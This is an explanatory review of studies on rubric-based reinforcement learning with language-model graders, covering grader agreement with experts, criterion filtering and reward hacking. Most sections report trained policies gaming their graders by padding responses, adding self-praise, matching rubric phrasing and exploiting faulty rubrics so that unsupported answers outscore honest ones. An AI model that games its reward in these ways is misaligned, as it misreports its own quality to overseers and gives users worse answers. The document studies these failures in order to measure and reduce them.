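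One of the dropped responses shows that leniency can still be a problem. An ethics question asks whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and an essential criterion requires the answer to be no. The response argued that overriding her refusal could be justified. DeepSeek gave it 1.96 out of 5, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99, so GPT-4o-mini could score a response with the right answer at most 0.01 points higher.

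It is also unclear whether compression cancelled out fully in this experiment. The published settings include standardisation within each group but also list reward scaling as off. If the researchers did not divide by the standard deviation, graders that spread their ratings more widely would have produced larger credits, which could explain part of the difference between the graders.

### Dropping unreliable criteria

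Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, drop criteria instead of responses. They had gpt-oss-120b judge each of 16 responses five times on every criterion. If its verdict on the same response keeps changing, a difference between two responses may be only noise. By their definition, more than 40 per cent of the HealthBench criteria were unstable during training.

To decide which criteria to keep, they estimated φ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. The reliability of the average of five verdicts is then 5φ ÷ (1 + 4φ), the same formula used for the average of several markers. This reliability is one half when φ is 1/6, where real differences between responses and random noise contribute equally to the variation in that average. They kept a criterion if there was at least a 55 per cent chance that its reliability was one half or more. They also kept criteria with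 very high weights and those with too little evidence to judge.

The filter raised the HealthBench score of a four-billion-parameter model from 46.2 to 49.7, averaged over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points or less. Removing the same proportion of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1, so the benefit came from choosing the right ones. Experts also compared 100 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written each one, which is stronger evidence than another score from a language model. They preferred the new model's response in 72 pairs and the old model's in nine, and the rest were tied.

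When the grader always chose its most likely next word, its verdicts were more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15 per cent lower than when it reasoned at length. A criterion that the grader misreads the same way every time would pass the filter.

### How well reward graders match human experts

Researchers have checked these graders against people in several ways.

| Study | Verdicts checked | Human markers | Agreement |
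|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physician-written criteria for health conversations | Physicians | Macro-F1 of 0.71 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 verdicts, five graders | Annotators who had seen the graders' verdicts | 75 to 86%, kappa 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Xie and colleagues | 664 verdicts on 100 mathematics solutions | Two of the researchers | 89.3%, kappa 0.76 |
| Yin and colleagues | Verdicts on law and finance tasks, four graders | Three experts | 72 to 83%, or 96 to 98% with a third option |

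*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports the HealthBench figure, which is for GPT-4.1 and close to the agreement between physicians. F1 for "met" is the number of times both markers chose "met", divided by the average of the two markers' "met" counts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, this gives the rarer verdict as much influence as the more common one.

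*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested graders on HealthBench criteria, most of which physicians had judged as met. A grader that always answered "met" would therefore have matched the physicians' agreed verdicts 85.2 per cent of the time. Its macro-F1 would have been only 0.46, and it would have been useless as a source of rewards because every response would have scored the same. Llama 4 Maverick matched 88.7 per cent of the verdicts but recognised fewer than half of the unmet criteria, while gpt-oss-120b matched only 81.6 per cent but recognised 68 per cent of the unmet criteria.

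Physicians often disagree on such criteria. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6 per cent of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

The figures from Zhang and colleagues may be too high, because the annotators read the graders' verdicts and reasons before choosing their own. The figures still show that graders make different kinds of error. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 of the 100 responses and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. Xie and colleagues' higher agreement may be partly due to the subject. A typical mathematics criterion is whether the solution expands a product correctly, which takes less judgement to assess than the quality of medical advice.

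The highest figure, 95.9 per cent from Yin and colleagues, needs the most care because it also counts agreement on which criteria to drop. On ordinary pass-or-fail verdicts, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts 72.2 per cent of the time. When the filter was evaluated, the experts could also choose "drop", meaning that the criterion should not count for that response. If the filter dropped a criterion, that counted as agreement only if the experts had chosen "drop" too.

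Dropping criteria cannot by itself explain this increase. gpt-oss-120b's pass-or-fail verdicts were wrong on 27.8 per cent of the items, and the filter dropped 15.1 per cent. Even if every dropped item had been an error, errors on 12.7 per cent of the original items would have remained, but the published figure is 1.8 per cent. The experts' labels or the grader's verdicts must therefore have changed between the two comparisons. The proportion of items that the experts passed also varies slightly between graders, although the items were the same, so the experts may have seen the graders' verdicts before deciding.

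None of these figures is comparable with a QWK for essays. Xie and colleagues' 0.76 measures agreement on yes-or-no decisions about narrow criteria, whereas a QWK for essays measures agreement on one score per essay, on a scale with several levels. The 0.76 could be mistaken for good agreement on essays because QWK and Cohen's kappa are the same statistic when there are only two categories.

A grader with high agreement on single criteria can also rank whole responses in the wrong order. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, one response meets five and another meets four, and the grader judges each criterion correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The grader would score the better response higher only about 56 per cent of the time, score the two equally about 24 per cent of the time, and score the worse one higher about 19 per cent of the time.

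Gunjal and colleagues came closer to measuring what matters for training. They made a worse version of each of a set of practitioner-approved answers and counted how often a grader scored the original higher. Giving the grader a rubric raised this proportion for graders of every size, and small graders improved most. But a deliberately damaged answer is probably easier to recognise than the weaker of two responses from the same policy.

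## Training against a weak and a strong grader

Agreement between a grader and human experts can fall during training, because the policy may learn to write things the grader overrates. The reward then goes up without the responses getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the same model with a weak and a strong grader and tracked the errors of both.

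### Two graders and a reference panel

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with seven billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. They took the rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written automatically. As in the five-grader experiment, training was group-relative, but here the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is much more expensive to run. All other settings stayed the same.

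A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the graders but took no part in training. The table compares each grader's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's responses to 1,000 prompts per subject.

| Share of all verdicts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: agrees with panel | 82.9% | 92.1% |
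| Medicine: credits what the panel rejects | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medicine: rejects what the panel credits | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Science: agrees with panel | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Science: credits what the panel rejects | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science: rejects what the panel credits | 4.4% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of the medical criteria, but a grader that rejected everything would have agreed on about 71 per cent, because the panel judged that the untrained model met only about 29 per cent of them. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent of the criteria and wrongly credited 10.3 per cent, so it credited roughly 29 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 32.5 per cent in total. Nearly a third of its credits were therefore wrong before training began, compared with about a sixth for GPT-OSS-120B. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was about 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B.

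### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues then identified the criteria that the grader credited at that check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

| Criterion | Grader at step 100 | Grader at step 125 | Panel models that accept it at step 125 |
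|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not met | Met | 3 |
| B | Not met | Met | 1 |
| C | Not met | Met | 0 |
| D | Met | Met | 0 |

The grader has newly credited A, B and C. The whole panel rejects only C, so the exploitation rate is one third. D doesn't count toward the rate because the grader had already credited it. B doesn't count as an error because one panel model accepts it, so the rate leaves out some likely mistakes.

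With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

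A rising rate alone doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the grader more. Suppose the grader's random errors produce 100 false new credits at every check. If the policy also earns 156 genuine new credits at a check early in training, the rate is 39 per cent. If it later improves more slowly and earns only 54, the rate rises to 65 per cent, even though the number of false credits hasn't changed.

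In medicine, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until the end of training. The panel's score for the same policy rose from 25 per cent to a peak of 38, then fell to 36. Training with the weak grader therefore improved the policy, but the later gains in reward did not reflect further improvement.

### HealthBench scores

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The scores are percentages.

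| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 of the 7.8 points it had gained, or 19 per cent, although the paper's text gives 25 per cent. The researchers trained each policy only once, so the 1.5-point drop could be partly due to chance in training. The final gap of 3.9 points between the two policies is less likely to be due to chance.

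A developer who knew when the panel's score had peaked could stop training there, but running three large models throughout takes a lot of compute. The researchers looked for a warning sign that they could measure from the policy alone. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the rubric. A small difference means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In each of the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

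Stopping early helped only modestly, however. For the three sizes of policy trained with GPT-4o-mini on medicine, the checkpoint chosen by this measure scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for the checkpoint chosen by GPT-4o-mini's reward.

### Three kinds of grading error

Across the four main runs, the graders newly credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The table illustrates the groups with a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation in young children. It pairs made-up responses with real RubricHub criteria, slightly shortened from those reproduced in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

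| Error | Share | Criterion | Response wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Gives a lower and an upper limit for the wider age range at risk | Children up to about 5 are at risk. |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | Explains that older children rarely have the injury because the bone widens and the ligament strengthens | Older children rarely have this injury. |
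| Related topic accepted for the exact claim | 29.4% | States that the injury is most frequent between ages 2 and 3 | It mostly affects young children. |

The graders accepted partial answers even though the grading prompt instructed them to reject a criterion if any required part was missing. Models also make the second error when grading pupils' science answers, where it gives a pupil an undeserved mark. In training, the policy gets full credit without the explanation, so including it earns no extra reward.

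GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both graders' errors were divided among the groups in similar proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors are general weaknesses of checking rubrics with language models rather than specific to one grader. However, the exact shares depend on how the sorting model classified responses that fit more than one group. A response that leaves out a required reason, for example, could belong to either of the first two.

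### When the rubric is at fault

Training with the better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's responses with those of the resulting medical policy. The panel models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8 per cent of 500 prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them.

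This reversal comes from what the rubrics reward, not from GPT-OSS-120B crediting criteria that the responses did not meet. When the panel applied the rubrics itself, it confirmed that the trained policy met more of the criteria. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
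| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent was on criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

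The question about nursemaid's elbow, for example, asks only for an age range, but its rubric also rewards the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each of two technical names. A brief answer also earns points, but only a small part of the total. The untrained model met about 75 per cent of the medical rubrics when it could read them first and 25 per cent when it could not. This suggests that it often lacked knowledge of the rubric's requirements rather than of medicine.

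Responses that met more inclusion criteria also tended to contain more false claims, probably because longer responses contain more claims of every kind. They did not tend to contain a higher proportion of false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria, so they have not shown that the balance caused the decline.

The judges without the rubrics also had instructions that counted against long responses. They rated conciseness separately, and the scale for relevance mentioned padding. They also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show which responses patients or doctors would prefer. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points and the judges preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent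 of the prompts that produced a clear winner.

Grading errors still made the decline in ratings worse. In medicine, the overall rating from GPT-5.4 alone fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 points after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Human readers with a rubric

A rubric can favour text by language models even when people do the marking. In Park and Han's study, three undergraduates specialising in Korean scored six essays by school students and 24 by four language models, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.8 and the school students' 53.4. Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap. All three markers gave every essay by a model full marks for spelling. The school students' essays scored higher for creative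 content (4.4 against 1.4 out of 10) and for natural Korean phrasing (3.9 against 2.7 out of 5).

As with the medical rubrics, the total score here hid weaknesses in some qualities. But the Korean result is not the same kind of reversal, because the models' essays would still have led by about ten points without the two formal criteria, and the readers never chose an overall favourite without the rubric. The students' lead in creativity and phrasing is uncertain because the readers agreed only weakly on those qualities, and six student essays are too few to support a general conclusion.

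### Rubrics that reward a false answer

An automatically written rubric can also contain a mistake that makes a false answer score better than an honest one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. In one example, the documents report no trials of ivermectin for preventing Covid-19 infection and very weak evidence about its effects on hospital patients, but the question asks for a single percentage for the probability that the drug prevents these outcomes.

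One criterion in one model's rubric gave full credit for answering "0.0%", which treats missing evidence as proof that the drug does not work. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents do not support any such figure scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if this answer contained claims that the evidence did not support and still scored at least as high as a prepared honest answer. This happened on 8 per cent of tasks for the best rubric writer, Claude Opus 5, and 26 per cent for the worst, GPT-5.4-mini.

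These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. On 45 of the harder tasks, the researchers kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only that model. The exploitation rate was 33 per cent with Claude Opus 5, 67 per cent with a Gemini model and 76 per cent with a GPT model.

Telling a model to exploit a rubric tests the rubric more harshly than ordinary use does. In a smaller experiment, a model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. Thirteen tasks had at least one honest answer, and on all 13 the answer with the highest rubric score was honest. Training puts much more pressure on a rubric than choosing the best of five answers does, but Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, so they cannot say how often a trained policy would find these faults.

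### Planting a bias in the grader

Ordinary graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

The bias here depends on what the response contains, so, unlike a constant offset, it doesn't cancel in group-relative training. A policy can raise its reward by writing more of whatever the grader scores too highly.

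Wang and colleagues studied one bias at a time by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with one feature per run. The table gives the training step at which the policy clearly began to exploit the bonus.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
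|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Warm, reassuring phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Not exploited |

The policy tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature had appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones early in training. In that case, normal training makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. A bonus that no response in a group earns has no effect on training. This may be why the policy never exploited two of the biases, whose features Wang and colleagues suspect were too rare in its responses.

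Exploiting the bonus made the policy worse at its task. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. Only the bonus differed between these training runs, so they are better evidence of cause than a comparison of two graders that differ in many ways. But natural biases are probably worth less than 0.5 to a response, so a policy may take longer to find them.

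### Agreement before and after training

A test on a fixed set of texts can miss a bias like this. Suppose a grader is always right, except that it passes any response that claims to be excellent. If 1 in 100 of the untrained model's responses makes this claim without deserving to pass, the grader agrees with experts 99 per cent of the time. If training raises the number to 60 in 100, agreement falls to 40 per cent, although the grader has not changed. The 99 per cent figure was correct for the untrained model's responses, but it overstated how reliable the grader would be once the model had adapted to it.

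Yang and colleagues observed a large disagreement of this kind after training Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent.

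A constant difference in leniency cannot explain why one score rose while the other fell, because it would only move a whole curve up or down. The change must come from errors that depend on what the policy writes. The late responses to science questions consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. This suggests that the errors came from the other grader rather than from Sonnet, which could in principle have undervalued the policy's new style.

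At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 41.5 per cent of all the medical criteria while Sonnet rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 2.5 per cent. The two graders therefore agreed on 56 per cent of verdicts, which gives a kappa of about 0.14. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the panel on the untrained Qwen2.5 model was much higher, at 83 per cent, but the policies, questions and reference graders were different too. Some of the disagreement also existed before the policy had fully adapted. The gap between the two graders' scores on HealthBench-Hard was 29 points at its smallest and widened to 44.

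Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, Sonnet's average score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions.

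The method mainly slowed the decline. On the science questions, Sonnet's score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. The medical gain may be due to chance, since two runs of a smaller model with identical dropout settings scored 23.1 and 26.2. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.9 points gained on HealthBench-Hard.

### The panel compared with human experts

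The exploitation rate is only as reliable as the panel of language models used to measure it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel models and both graders with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The table shows macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
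| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| All three panel models reject the criterion | 80.5 | 80.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel models did. When it disagreed with the panel, the panel may often have been wrong, so some of its 15 to 28 per cent exploitation rate may not be exploitation. GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse, but only by about three to seven points, much less than one would expect from the exploitation rates.

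Each panel model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of verdicts. Such close agreement, alongside a macro-F1 of about 80 with experts, suggests that the models share some errors, although accuracy and macro-F1 are different measures. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion does not remove these shared errors.

The experts also marked responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies, so the check on the panel is another measurement on a fixed set of texts. It would not show if the policies had learned to write in a way that misleads all three panel models, or that those models undervalue. Testing for this would require experts to mark responses from the end of a training run.
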